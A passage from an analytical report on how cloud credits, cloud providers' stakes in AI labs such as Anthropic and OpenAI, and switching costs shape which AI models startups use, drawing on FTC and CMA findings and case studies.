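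It is less clear whether credits pay for open models. Microsoft promised startups that credits would pay for the MAI models, but made no such promise for models on Fireworks AI, a company that runs open models for other businesses. Microsoft announced the general release of Fireworks in Foundry at the same time. The catalogue includes Kimi K2.6, DeepSeek V4 and Qwen 3.5, all from Chinese developers, and OpenAI's open model GPT OSS 120B. Under Microsoft's general rule, credits pay if Azure is the seller and don't pay if Fireworks is. Open models are often the cheapest option, and a startup that can use them for free with credits has less reason to buy a closed model.

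### When a credit changes the cheapest choice

Coverage alone doesn't make a credit influence the choice of model, because a startup's other bills may use up the credit anyway.

Suppose a startup has $150,000 in credits that expire after one year. Model A, which the credit covers, would cost $120,000 for the year. Model B does the job equally well for $60,000, but the credit doesn't cover it. Which model costs the startup less depends on how much else it buys that the credit could pay for.

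If the startup has nothing else to spend the credit on, model A costs it no cash and model B costs $60,000, even though A's list price is twice B's. If it chooses A, $30,000 of the credit expires unused.

If the startup has $90,000 of other eligible spending, it pays $60,000 with either model. With A, its eligible bills total $210,000, and the credit covers $150,000 of that. With B, the credit covers all the other services, and the startup pays only for the model.

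If the startup has $150,000 of other eligible spending, that spending uses up the whole credit. A then costs $120,000 in cash and B costs $60,000, as if the startup had no credit.

The table adds two more cases and the option of splitting the startup's requests between A and B. All amounts are cash for the year.

| Other eligible spending | Everything on A | Everything on B | Cheapest mix of A and B |
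|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 (all A) |
| $30,000 | $0 | $60,000 | $0 (all A) |
| $90,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 | $30,000 (half A, half B) |
| $120,000 | $90,000 | $60,000 | $45,000 (a quarter A) |
| $150,000 | $120,000 | $60,000 | $60,000 (all B) |

The rule is that a credit steers a startup towards a covered model only when part of the credit would otherwise go unused. That part is the spare credit:

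spare credit = credit − other eligible spending (or zero, if the other spending is larger)

Each dollar of spare credit takes a dollar off the cash price of A, until A is free. If the startup must use one model for everything, A becomes cheaper than B once the spare credit exceeds the difference between their list prices, which is $60,000 here. With less spare credit, B remains cheaper, but the credit narrows the gap, so a startup that thinks A is somewhat better might still choose it.

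If the startup can divide its requests between the two models, it has a reason to send some of them to A whenever it has spare credit. In the $90,000 case, its $60,000 of spare credit pays for half the year's requests on A, and it sends the other half to B for $30,000. This saves money only if running two models adds less than $30,000 in engineering and testing costs.

A credit that covers both models, as an AWS credit does for two models on Bedrock, can make the more expensive one look as cheap as the other, but not cheaper.

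How long a credit lasts also matters. If the same $150,000 lasted two years, and the startup spent $90,000 a year on other eligible services, those services alone would use up the credit before it expired. Over the two years, A would cost $270,000 in cash and B $150,000, a gap equal to the full difference in list price. But both would cost $60,000 in the first year, and all the extra cost of A would come in the second. A founder who needs to reach the next funding round might reasonably care most about the first year and so see no disadvantage in A.

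In its second year, Google's offer to AI startups works more like a 20% discount. If the startup's eligible charges stayed below $500,000 for the year, Model A would cost $96,000 instead of $120,000. Model B would still be cheaper at $60,000.

Real programs can easily leave startups with spare credit. To reach Microsoft's $150,000 limit, a startup needs about $3,000 a month of Azure usage. If it spent exactly that on services other than models, its other eligible spending would total $36,000 over a year. If it received the full $150,000 at the start of that year, A would cost it $6,000 in cash and B $60,000. The two models would cost the same in cash if it spent $7,500 a month on other services.

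With Further also seems to have had little other eligible spending. Its co-founder wrote that the Claude bill was larger than all the Azure credits the company had used in the previous year, so it had used less than $17,500 of them. The company removed Claude from Azure once it learned it would have to pay cash, as one would expect of a startup with credit to spare. The case is imperfect evidence of a change of model, since the company was also reacting to an unexpected bill and could have kept buying Claude elsewhere.

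A second credit can cancel the effect of the first. Suppose B is Claude, and the startup also has $60,000 in token credits from Anthropic. It could use Claude for free through Anthropic's own API and spend its Azure credit on servers. If it had no other eligible spending, A and B would both be free. If it had $90,000 of other eligible spending, B would be free and A would cost $60,000. A startup backed by Y Combinator, with offers from both OpenAI and Anthropic, is therefore much freer to ignore a cloud provider's rules about which models its credit covers than a startup with only one credit.

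## How investments in AI labs shape what the clouds promote

Cloud providers don't always let startups spend credits on models from the labs they have invested in. Amazon owns part of Anthropic, and AWS credits pay for Claude. Microsoft owns part of OpenAI, and its startup credits pay for GPT models. But Google owns a large stake in Anthropic and Microsoft has invested in it too, and neither company's main startup credits pay for Claude. The investments have had a clearer effect on which models each provider could sell.

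### What the FTC found

The FTC staff report of January 2025 describes the early deals in unusual detail because FTC staff could read the contracts. A year earlier, the agency had ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to hand over documents about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. It used Section 6(b) of the FTC Act, which lets it compel companies to answer questions without accusing them of anything. It asked for the agreements, the reasons for each deal, and internal papers on exclusivity and on any limits to a lab's freedom to set prices. The companies supplied material until September 2024.

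The table gives the sums that the companies or the press had made public by January 2025.

| Partnership | Invested in the lab | Lab's promised spending on the investor's cloud |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | $13.75 billion | "Billions" |
| Amazon and Anthropic | $8 billion | At least $4 billion |
| Google and Anthropic | $2.55 billion | At least $3 billion |

Much of the money therefore went back to the investor, which FTC staff call "circular spending". Anthropic promised to spend more with Google than Google had invested. The figure for Amazon leaves out any promise attached to its second $4 billion. One cloud provider noted internally that it risked little, because it could resell the machines or use them itself if the lab ran out of money. Staff found documents from more than one company that linked the investment to the cloud contract, although at least one provider had said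 publicly that the two were separate decisions. One provider put the lab's spending commitment first on its list of reasons for the deal.

In return, the providers gained a financial interest in the labs' success. Amazon and Google held non-voting shares in Anthropic, and Microsoft had a right to some of OpenAI's profits, reportedly up to $92 billion. Internal documents confirmed revenue sharing in more than one partnership, but the FTC redacted the details. Press reports also described providers receiving part of what a lab earned from sales through its own API, which did not go through a cloud platform.

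Some contracts also controlled how a lab could sell its models. In at least one partnership, the lab effectively could not release a new model through its own API before launching it on its partner's cloud. It also could not reserve a much better model for its direct customers. One provider described seeking equal treatment on features, prices and marketing. It apparently also wanted the lab's salespeople to earn as much from a sale through the cloud as from a direct one. Terms like these help a startup with cloud credits because it gives up little by buying through the cloud.

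Staff cautioned that their report was not a formal legal or economic analysis and did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. They worked from the five companies' documents and had no comparable evidence from rival labs, smaller clouds or customers. To protect trade secrets, they often wrote "at least one partnership" without naming it, so a reader can't tell which lab had to launch its models on its partner's cloud.

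The report also discusses switching costs, but only those a lab faces when it leaves its cloud provider. OpenAI agreed in July 2019 to move its systems to Azure and was apparently still moving them 17 months later. A lab that builds its software around Amazon's or Google's own AI chips would have to rewrite some of it to leave, because each company offers its chips only in its own cloud. A startup that sends requests to a model over the internet doesn't face these costs, so the report is not evidence that startups have trouble changing models.

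In 2023 a provider wrote internally that it could not serve a growing number of startups that needed short bursts of computing power but couldn't sign long contracts. Staff did not know whether this was still true.

In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff listed questions the study had left for future work, including the effects of cloud credits and how providers might steer customers to their own models instead of other companies'.

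Two FTC commissioners objected to part of the report. In *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Melissa Holyoak*, Holyoak (2025), joined by Andrew Ferguson, welcomed the closer look at the companies' dealings and said it left no doubt that the three providers play significant roles in shaping AI. But she dissented from the section on the partnerships' possible effects, including its discussion of switching costs, referring to concerns in Ferguson's own statement rather than rebutting the section point by point. She also suggested studying whether contracts between these companies include terms that restrict free speech in consumer products. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman three days later, so the agency's new leadership had already rejected the part of the report that dealt with competition.

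### What a cloud earns when it sells a model

A revenue share gives a cloud provider a reason to sell its partner's model, such as Claude for a provider that has invested in Anthropic. How strong that reason is depends on what the startup would otherwise buy.

The provider keeps a fee from the Anthropic sales it handles and passes the rest to Anthropic. In 2025 Amazon and Google handled about $2.16 billion of Anthropic's sales and kept about $351 million, or 16 cents per dollar, according to *Anthropic 2万亿美元IPO自揭软肋*, a Chinese article by 龙. The article is based on reporting by Reuters, which had seen a draft of Anthropic's prospectus, the document a company files before selling shares to the public.

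Anthropic then pays for the computing that produced the answer, often buying it from the same provider. If the computing costs Anthropic 40 cents and the provider spends 30 cents to supply it, the provider makes another 10 cents. Anthropic has 44 cents left for research, staff and other expenses. If the sale makes Anthropic more valuable, the provider's shares in it gain value too.

The next table compares this with other choices the startup could make. Only the 16-cent fee is a reported figure. The computing costs are assumptions, and the table leaves out the value of the provider's shares.

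| What the startup buys for $1 | What the provider earns |
|---|---|
| Claude through the provider's platform | 26 cents |
| Claude from Anthropic, running on the provider's machines | 10 cents |
| Claude through a rival cloud, running on the rival's machines | Nothing |
| The provider's own model, with the same computing costs | 70 cents |

The fee gives the provider a good reason to sell Claude rather than lose the sale to Anthropic or a rival cloud. But if the startup would be equally happy with the provider's own model, the provider earns much more by selling that. The 70 cents also has to pay for developing the model, but the provider has already spent the development money by the time the startup chooses.

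A cloud provider's shares in an AI lab could matter more to it than its fee. Fortune (2026) reported in June that investors had valued Anthropic at $965 billion. Anthropic's annualised revenue was about $47 billion around that time, according to InvestmentNews' *Anthropic files for IPO as AI giant nears $1T valuation*, so investors were paying about $20.50 for each dollar of yearly revenue. If they valued additional revenue the same way, an extra dollar a year would add about $3 to the value of a 14.7% stake, roughly the size of Amazon's. The provider's fee on that dollar would be 16 cents a year.

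Amazon recorded a gain of $16.8 billion on Anthropic in the first quarter of 2026, according to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts*. That is about 48 times the fees that Amazon and Google together earned from selling Claude in all of 2025. Gains like this exist mostly on paper and could vanish if investors lose interest. Amazon's stake gains just as much when a startup buys Claude from Google, so it gives Amazon a reason to want more people to use Claude, wherever they buy it. Amazon also has a reason to be the seller, because it earns a fee on its own sales.

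Credits change the calculation because the startup pays nothing. If the provider still pays Anthropic its usual share, each dollar of credit that a startup spends on Claude costs the provider 74 cents. The provider sends Anthropic 84 cents, gets 40 cents back for computing and spends 30 cents to supply it. A dollar of credit spent on the provider's own model costs the provider 30 cents. A $150,000 credit would cost the provider $111,000 if the startup spent it all on Claude and $45,000 if the startup spent it all on the provider's model.

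The contracts that determine who pays for credits are not public. But when AWS first let startups spend credits on Claude, the head of its startup business said this would add to Anthropic's revenue, which suggests that AWS covers at least part of the cost.

### The end of OpenAI's exclusive deal

Cloud credits can't pay for a model that the provider has no right to sell. Microsoft became OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider in 2019, and the two companies reaffirmed this in 2023. Until 2026, Microsoft also had the exclusive right to sell OpenAI's models, which kept the main GPT models off Amazon's and Google's platforms. A startup that wanted to use them for free needed credits from Microsoft or OpenAI.

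On 27 April 2026, Microsoft (2026) announced an amended agreement that lets OpenAI sell all its products through any cloud. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models and products runs until 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI's products will still reach Azure first, unless Microsoft can't support them and chooses not to. Microsoft also kept its 27% stake in OpenAI, according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology*.

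The companies also changed the revenue share. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a percentage of its revenue until 2030, up to a total cap, but Microsoft no longer pays a share to OpenAI. Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch* puts OpenAI's cut of a sale through Azure at about 20 cents per dollar. With the same assumed computing costs as before, a dollar of credit spent on GPT models would have cost Microsoft 50 cents while it paid that cut, and would now cost 30 cents, the same as a dollar of credit spent on Microsoft's own MAI models.

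Amazon and OpenAI announced a deal in February 2026, before the exclusivity ended. It made AWS the only outside cloud to distribute OpenAI Frontier, a platform for building and managing teams of AI agents. OpenAI planned to buy two gigawatts of capacity on Trainium, Amazon's AI chip, and Amazon planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that advises Microsoft's customers, noted that Microsoft hinted at disputing the deal but took no legal action. OpenAI's main models arrived on Bedrock soon after the April agreement.

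Google followed on 21 October, when OpenAI announced that its models and coding tools would come to Google's Model Garden. Two days later the models were still in private preview, and the companies planned a general release within weeks (Pogorelec, 2026, *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*). Fried (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud* that Google Cloud customers will be able to count purchases towards their spending commitments. But startups will have to pay cash for GPT models there unless Google makes an exception to its startup credit rules.

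Claude was already available on all three clouds. Now that both labs' models are sold almost everywhere, a startup's choice depends less on which models its provider is allowed to sell and more on which ones its credits cover.

### Larger stakes and rival models

Anthropic's deals have grown far beyond what FTC staff described. Amazon had invested $18 billion by June 2026 and agreed to make up to $15 billion more available, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic S-1 Shows Google's $10 Billion Option* (2026). Google had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares when Anthropic went public. Anthropic's filing projected that Amazon would then own 14.7% of the company and Google 13.7%, generally without voting rights, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

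In November 2025, Microsoft promised to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic promised to spend $30 billion on Azure, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. Microsoft now has money in both leading independent labs, OpenAI and Anthropic, and Amazon will too if its planned investment in OpenAI goes ahead.

Sean (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* that by November 2026 Anthropic had committed to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google, $110 billion with Amazon and $44.9 billion with Microsoft, whether or not it uses the capacity. Its commitment to Amazon, which runs until 2036, is more than 27 times the $4 billion in the FTC report. Google can also tie $30 billion of its funding to Anthropic's revenue, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. This gives Anthropic another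 reason to sell as much as it can through every channel.

Cloud platforms have become one of Anthropic's main sales channels. They brought in 11% of its revenue in 2023, 32% in 2024, 47% in 2025 and 48% in the first half of 2026. Total revenue in that half was $16.3 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*), so the clouds handled about $7.8 billion. If they still kept 16 cents per dollar, they earned about $1.25 billion in fees in those six months.

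Anthropic told investors that this reach was an advantage, because the clouds already had the customers and large sales forces. But it also warned them about conflicts of interest. It said the providers can see its prices and commercial terms, which could affect how they allocate computing capacity and how hard they promote its products. The warning shows that Anthropic, which knows the contracts, thinks this could happen, but it isn't evidence that it has, because companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

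The providers' own models are the most likely source of such a conflict. FTC staff quoted one provider that saw its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model could compete. Microsoft now has its MAI models, and on 1 December Amazon released Ergo, an open-weight model. On Amazon's own coding test, Ergo completed 65% of tasks, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026).

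The cheaper model may be good enough for many startup products, such as a tool that answers questions about parcels. Amazon would then have a reason to recommend Ergo over Claude, especially to startups that pay with credits. But Amazon's influence over them would be limited, because a startup could also run Ergo on machines rented with Google's or Microsoft's credits.

### Do credits follow ownership?

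If providers used credits to help the labs they part-own, each provider's credits should pay for those labs' models. The table lists each pairing.

| Provider | Lab | Provider's investment | Do its startup credits pay for the lab's models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Anthropic | $18 billion by June 2026 | Yes |
| Amazon | OpenAI | $50 billion planned | Apparently yes |
| Microsoft | OpenAI | 27% stake | Yes |
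| Microsoft | Anthropic | Up to $5 billion | No |
| Google | Anthropic | 13.7% projected stake | No, apart from a separate $10,000 for some startups |

Two of the five pairings don't fit the pattern. Microsoft's investment in Anthropic brought Claude to Azure, but startups that tried to spend their credits on it a few weeks later were billed, which led to the complaints on Microsoft's forum. Google has owned part of Anthropic since 2023 and still treats Claude as another company's product.

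AWS doesn't clearly fit this pattern either. In April 2024, its credits began to cover Claude and models from five other labs on the same day. The timing looks like favouritism towards Anthropic, because Amazon had completed its first $4 billion investment in the company days earlier. But Amazon has announced no investment of similar size in the other five labs, and it may own no shares in them at all. If Amazon had only wanted to help Anthropic, it could have covered Claude alone.

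Which models cloud credits cover is better explained by who sells the model than by whether the cloud owns a stake in the lab. Anthropic counts the full price of a sale through a cloud as its own revenue, because it sets the price and provides the service, and it treats the cloud's share as a marketing cost. OpenAI treats Microsoft as the seller on Azure and counts only its cut of those sales, as Futurum Group explains. Microsoft's credits follow the same division between models the cloud sells and models the lab sells, and Google's follow it almost exactly.

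A credit also costs a provider least when the startup spends it on something the provider makes or sells itself, because little or no money goes to another company. Google has Gemini and Microsoft has GPT, both strong models of this kind. In 2024 Amazon had much less to offer startups that wanted a leading model, so a credit that worked only on Amazon's models would have attracted few of them. AWS may have accepted a higher cost per dollar of credit to get startups onto its platform, where they also pay for servers and storage. This is an inference from the terms and the timing, as AWS has not published its reasoning in this detail.

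Mike Leone, an analyst at Moor Insights & Strategy, made a similar point to Fried about Google's decision to sell OpenAI's models. He didn't think it would necessarily hurt Gemini, since customers keep paying Google for data services and security whichever model they choose. A provider can therefore afford to let a startup use a rival's model, as long as the rest of the startup's business stays on the provider's cloud.

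A cloud provider's investment in an AI lab could still influence what it promotes in ways that credit terms don't reveal. The provider might list that lab's models first in its catalogue, have its staff recommend them to founders or offer extra credits to startups that use them. At least one provider has told the FTC how often its customers use its own models compared with models from other companies, and it uses those figures in business decisions. Nobody has published a test of whether startups see or hear more about the labs their cloud provider has invested in.

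### The UK merger reviews

A large shareholder could also shape a lab's sales by controlling the lab. The UK's CMA looked into this possibility in several reviews between 2023 and 2025. It can investigate a deal as a merger only if one company gains at least "material influence" over another's policy. The deal must also be large enough, which at the time generally meant that the target had UK turnover above £70 million or that the two companies together supplied at least a quarter of some product or service in the UK.

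The CMA closed each review without finding a merger it could investigate, but for different reasons.

| Partnership | Closed | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Mistral AI | May 2024 | Microsoft's small investment did not give it material influence |
| Amazon and Anthropic | September 2024 | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined share of supply were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | November 2024 | Google had not gained material influence |
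| Microsoft and OpenAI | March 2025 | Microsoft had gained material influence in 2019, and its control had not increased since |

The OpenAI case took longest. The CMA began asking questions in December 2023, shortly after OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and then reinstated him under pressure that included Microsoft's offer to hire him. The CMA concluded that Microsoft could already influence OpenAI's commercial policy but did not control it. A move from influence to control would have counted as a new merger. By then Microsoft had also given up its exclusive right to supply OpenAI's computing, which made OpenAI less dependent on it. Joel Bamford, who ran the CMA's merger work, said the decision did not give the partnership a "clean bill of health" on competition.

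The CMA did not examine whether the partnerships harm customers, let alone whether they affect which models startups use. One reason was its finding in 2024 that Anthropic's UK turnover was too small. The UK has since raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic could plausibly exceed it now, because its worldwide revenue grew from $386 million in 2024 to more than 40 times that in the first half of 2026 alone. For a new review of Amazon's stake, the CMA would still have to show that non-voting shares, together with a $110 billion cloud contract, give Amazon real influence over Anthropic.

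## What it costs to change model or cloud

A startup that chose its model because of a credit can switch once the credit is gone, but whether it does depends partly on its switching cost, which is everything it must spend or lose to change supplier. That cost varies widely between three kinds of move. The startup can use another model on the same platform, for example by replacing Claude with GPT on Bedrock. It can buy the same model from another seller, such as Anthropic instead of AWS. Or it can move its whole product, including its servers and data, to another cloud. The table lists the work each move usually involves.

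| | Another model, same platform | Same model, another seller | Another cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Adjust where the new model responds differently | Keep | Keep if the new cloud sells the same model |
| Tests of output quality | Run in full | Run a short check | Test the whole product |
| Fine-tuned versions | Train again | Train again, unless the startup holds the weights | Train again, unless the startup holds the weights |
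| Tool and agent connections | Test again | Replace any that use the old seller's own tools | Rebuild any that use the old cloud's services |
| Stored data | Leave in place | Leave in place | Move |
| Identity and security settings | Few changes | New keys and access rules | Rebuild |
| Staff skills | Learn how the new model behaves | Learn a new account system | Learn a new set of services |
| Contracts | Usually none | New terms, and perhaps customers' consent | New terms, and any unmet spending commitment |

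### Another model on the same platform

On a model platform, a startup can often switch models by changing the model name in its requests, while keeping the same account, billing and stored data. Most of the work is checking that the product still behaves properly, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. For the email startup, a new model might write replies that promise refunds a shop's policy doesn't allow, or return them in a format the startup's software can't read.

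*When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail how Verint, a company that sells customer service software, replaced Claude 3 Haiku in a tool that answers questions for call centre staff and handles 5.3 million chats a month. Verint had to replace the model because it was nearing retirement, after which the company could no longer buy it.

The team started with 11 models that had passed Verint's checks on privacy, licensing and cost. The tool needs every answer in XML, a form of labelled text that other software can read. Both of OpenAI's open models kept breaking that format, so the team dropped them. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B had the same problem until the team added examples to the prompt. Three other models gave no reliable gain in accuracy, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too slow.

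Verint chose Qwen3-32B for most of the work and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite for requests that involve files. On Verint's own test questions, Qwen3-32B answered correctly about 10 percentage points more often than the old model, and Nova 2 Lite about 5 points more often. Claude 4.5 Haiku was the most accurate, but it cost more and wasn't available in every region Verint serves. The team's prompt, written for Claude, still worked surprisingly well on the new models.

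Prompts don't always carry over well between models. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), researchers tuned a prompt for each of 11 models and tried it on the other ten, using 400 questions that test reasoning about text. On average, a prompt tuned for another model lowered accuracy by 1.4%, and the model still gave its usual answer to about 90% of the questions. A tuned prompt seems to lose its advantage on another model but do little harm.

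Results vary widely around that average from model to model. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers eight models that solve chess puzzles. The prompt tuned for Jev 1.13 helped all seven others and raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy from 14.49% to 17.59%. Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite gained the most from its own tuned prompt, but that prompt made five of the seven others worse.

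Short prompts may be harder to move to another model than long ones. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) tested how far the worked examples in a prompt could be shortened before a given model could no longer follow them. The shortest version that worked for one of Alibaba's Qwen models failed on all five other models, and longer examples tended to transfer better. A startup that trims its prompts to save tokens may therefore be making it harder to switch models. All three experiments used tasks with clear right answers, so the effect could be larger or smaller for a product whose replies are harder to judge.

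Changing models can take a lot of work even when both come from the same lab. The developers of Tursio, a business search application, moved it to newer OpenAI models such as GPT-4.1. These needed more explicit instructions than GPT-4-32k, and the prompts grew from a few lines to a page. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes the effort as "still significant" even though the developers had prepared a set of tests.

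Some startups also fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. That training doesn't transfer to a different model, so they have to fine-tune the new one too, though they can reuse any examples they kept. Startups that run open-weight models can face the same problem if they replace the words of a prompt with learned numbers, often to tailor answers to individual users, because these numbers don't work with a different model. *Don't Start Over* (2026) describes training a small converter to translate them, which saves learning every user's prompt again.

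How much this matters depends on how heavily the startup uses the model. Suppose an engineer who costs $800 a day spends ten days adjusting the email startup's prompts and testing a cheaper model. Moving from Claude Fable 5.2 to Claude Sonnet 5 would cut the bill by $9,900 a month, so the startup would recover the $8,000 in less than a month. A startup with a twentieth of the traffic would save only $495 a month and need more than 16 months to recover the same amount. Its founders might sensibly put off the change, but by the time traffic had grown, the product would probably contain more prompts to test.

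Staying with the same model has a cost too, because providers retire old models. Verint has to replace its models roughly every 12 months for this reason, according to Casey and colleagues. A startup that must test a new model anyway can test a rival lab's model alongside it at little extra cost.

### The same model from another seller

A startup that uses Claude on Bedrock might move to Anthropic's API to spend token credits, or move from the API to Bedrock after winning AWS credits. The model is the same, so the prompts carry over. An engineer has to open a new account, replace the keys and adapt the code to the new seller's request format, which is normally a small job.

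The features around the model can differ more. According to the CMA's provisional report, *Cloud Infrastructure Services* (2025), Amazon's partnership with Anthropic let AWS offer its customers early access to fine-tuning for Claude. A startup that fine-tunes a closed model on one platform generally can't move the result elsewhere, because it never receives the weights. With an open-weight model, it can copy the fine-tuned version to any machine it rents.

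Inside one cloud, the same access rules can cover the startup's database and its model, but with an outside seller the startup has to protect a separate key and decide which of its programs may use it. The email startup's contracts with shops might name AWS as the company that handles shoppers' messages. If so, the startup may have to ask every shop for consent before sending those messages to Anthropic.

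Sending text to a model on another cloud costs almost nothing. A 3,000-token prompt is roughly 14 kilobytes, so 300,000 requests a month would send about 4 gigabytes out of the startup's cloud. AWS lets customers send out 100 gigabytes a month for free. Microsoft told the CMA that querying a model costs more than moving the data to it. Some customers still prefer to keep their data and model on the same cloud. One said that using OpenAI's models through Azure had limited its choice of other clouds "for integration reasons". That is more likely to matter when a product must search a large store of company data to answer each question.

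For a startup with cloud credits, the main cost of switching may be the credit it leaves unused. If it has $80,000 of AWS credit and no other use for it, buying Claude directly from Anthropic means paying cash while the credit expires. This cost shrinks as the startup spends the credit and disappears when the credit ends.

### Another cloud

Moving to another cloud is much harder. The CMA divides the cost into four parts: redesigning the software for the new cloud, setting up the services there, moving the data, and testing everything before shutting down the old system. The customer pays for both clouds during the testing.

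Redesign is often the hardest part, because the clouds offer similar services that work in different ways. Suppose the email startup keeps its messages in AWS's own database service and uses AWS's identity service to control which programs can read them. Google sells equivalents of both, but to switch, engineers would have to rewrite the code that uses the database and recreate every access rule, and a mistake in those rules could expose shoppers' messages. They would also have to learn a second set of tools. Customers told the CMA that having staff who specialised in one cloud made them reluctant to leave it.

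Jigsaw, a research firm that interviewed cloud customers for the CMA, reported that customers saw switching cloud provider as like moving house. One customer said switching would take 12 months and tie up about 1,000 employees. Another estimated that making a £1 million application easy to move would cost an extra £200,000. A third found that running two clouds added about 5% to its total cloud spending.

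Startups usually have simpler systems than these customers, but also fewer people to move them. Their early design choices affect how much work a move takes. KPMG, which advises companies on such projects, told the CMA that software needs only a little rework if it runs in containers, which are standard packages that work on any cloud's machines. Adopting a provider's ready-made platform services takes a much larger overhaul.

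Providers also charge egress fees for moving data out of their clouds. The CMA estimated that moving all of a UK customer's data would generally cost no more than 10% of its yearly cloud spending, though it would cost more than that for between 10% and 20% of customers. Customers rarely named egress fees as their main reason for staying, but the CMA still counted the fees as a barrier because they can influence a decision without deciding it. It also noted in *Appendix O Customer views on egress fees* that customers who had never thought about switching were less likely to have an informed opinion.

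For a small startup, the fee may be trivial. If the email startup stored 2,000 gigabytes and paid 9 cents per gigabyte to move them, the total would be $180, less than the cost of a day of an engineer's time.

These fees are also being phased out for customers who switch. The large providers already had free switching programs, but the CMA found them too limited to matter much, partly because customers had only 60 days to move. In March 2026 AWS and Microsoft committed to dropping the fees for UK customers who switch, for at least 180 days, according to the CMA's *Actions on Cloud and Business Software* (2026). In the EU, the Data Act ends egress charges for switching from January 2027, according to the CMA's *Appendix N Egress fees free switching programmes*. Customers who switch will still have to rewrite software and access rules.

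### How many customers change cloud

Fewer than 1% of customers change cloud provider each year, according to the CMA's final decision. The detailed count in the CMA's *Appendix H* is closer to 0.1%.

| Year | Customers in the data | Customers who switched | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 36,310 | 41 | 0.11% |
| 2021 | 42,325 | 38 | 0.09% |
| 2022 | 47,031 | 41 | 0.09% |

To get these numbers, the CMA matched the names of customers who spent more than $1,000 a year with AWS, Microsoft or Google. It counted a switch if a customer's spending with one provider fell by at least 85% in a year and its spending with the others rose by at least 60% of that drop. For example, a customer that cut its Microsoft bill by $10,000 would also have to spend at least $6,000 more with AWS or Google to count as having switched.

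The count is probably too low. It leaves out moves to smaller clouds and moves that took more than a year, and it misses customers whose names differed too much between lists. The CMA says readers should rely only on the rough size of the result. But even if the true number were ten times higher, only about 1% of customers would be switching each year.

The rate may be this low partly because some customers see little to gain by moving. They told the CMA that the three large clouds offer much the same thing. But the CMA concluded that egress fees and technical differences between clouds do lock customers into their first choice. Other obstacles were a shortage of staff who know more than one cloud, the delay when data travels between clouds, and poor information from providers about how to overcome technical problems. Most customers that switched spent only about $1,000 to $5,000 a year.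 The CMA suggested that they may have had simpler systems or may only have been trying a cloud out, and both are true of many startups.

The figure is a poor guide to how often startups change models. The CMA counted customers that moved nearly all their spending from one of three companies to another, and its data end before the model platforms became widely used. Bedrock became generally available only in September 2023. A startup that replaced Claude with GPT on Bedrock today wouldn't count as a switcher, because it would still be an AWS customer. A startup that left OpenAI's own API for Anthropic's wouldn't count either, because neither lab is a cloud provider in the data.

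A startup that moves all its model use to another cloud might still not count as a switcher under the CMA's definition. Suppose the email startup spends $13,200 a month on Claude and $5,000 on servers, all through AWS, and then starts buying Claude from Google instead. Its AWS bill falls by 73%, less than the 85% the CMA required. The data may also leave out startups that pay entirely with credits, because the CMA used the providers' revenue from each customer.

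### What coding agents and common interfaces have changed

AI coding agents, which write and edit code with little supervision, could do much of the mechanical work of a move, such as rewriting the code that uses a database. The CMA wrote in March 2026 that it expects them to reduce the engineering effort of changing cloud or using several, "at least to a degree", but it gave no estimate of the saving. It also expects agents that move software from companies' own machines into the cloud to help later with moves between clouds. Cloud providers have a reason to build tools for moves into the cloud first, because tools for moves between clouds could also help their customers leave.

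Verint's experience suggests that judging a new model's answers is harder to automate. Casey and colleagues compared five automatic graders' marks on 146 answers with people's marks. The best grader, a language model, passed about 38% of the answers people had marked wrong on Verint's own questions, and 10% on a public test. These rates are uncertain because the sample contained few wrong answers. The team also tried software that rewrites prompts for a new model, including Amazon's tool on Bedrock, but none of the new prompts was clearly better than the original.

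The team found a way to reduce the work of later changes. It used statistics to correct for the grader's mistakes, and it can reuse the same human marks to test other models on the same questions. A startup that builds a good set of tests for its first change of model therefore has less to do for the second.

Common interfaces have made it easier to change models. Besides using model platforms, some companies build their own abstraction layer, software between the product and the models that lets developers change the model in one place. According to a cloud provider's internal document from October 2023, which the CMA quotes, most customers were already building something like this. The document also records feedback that once developers have a product working with one model, it is "very hard to convince" them to try another. A team with a working product may be able to change its model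 easily but see little reason to.

Tool connections have also become easier to carry over. In 2024 Anthropic published the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting AI models to outside tools and data, and OpenAI and Google later adopted it. If the email startup uses this standard to connect its model to a parcel tracking system, it can keep most of that work when it changes models.

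Being able to change models easily on a platform doesn't make the platform easy to leave. AWS told the CMA that Bedrock was one of its services that help customers switch. The CMA disagreed, because Bedrock is a managed service that customers use mainly on AWS.

### How a seller recovers an early subsidy

*Competition when Consumers have Switching Costs* (Klemperer, 1995) describes the choice sellers face when customers find it costly to leave. A seller can set a low price to win customers who will be profitable later, or a high price to profit from the customers it already has.

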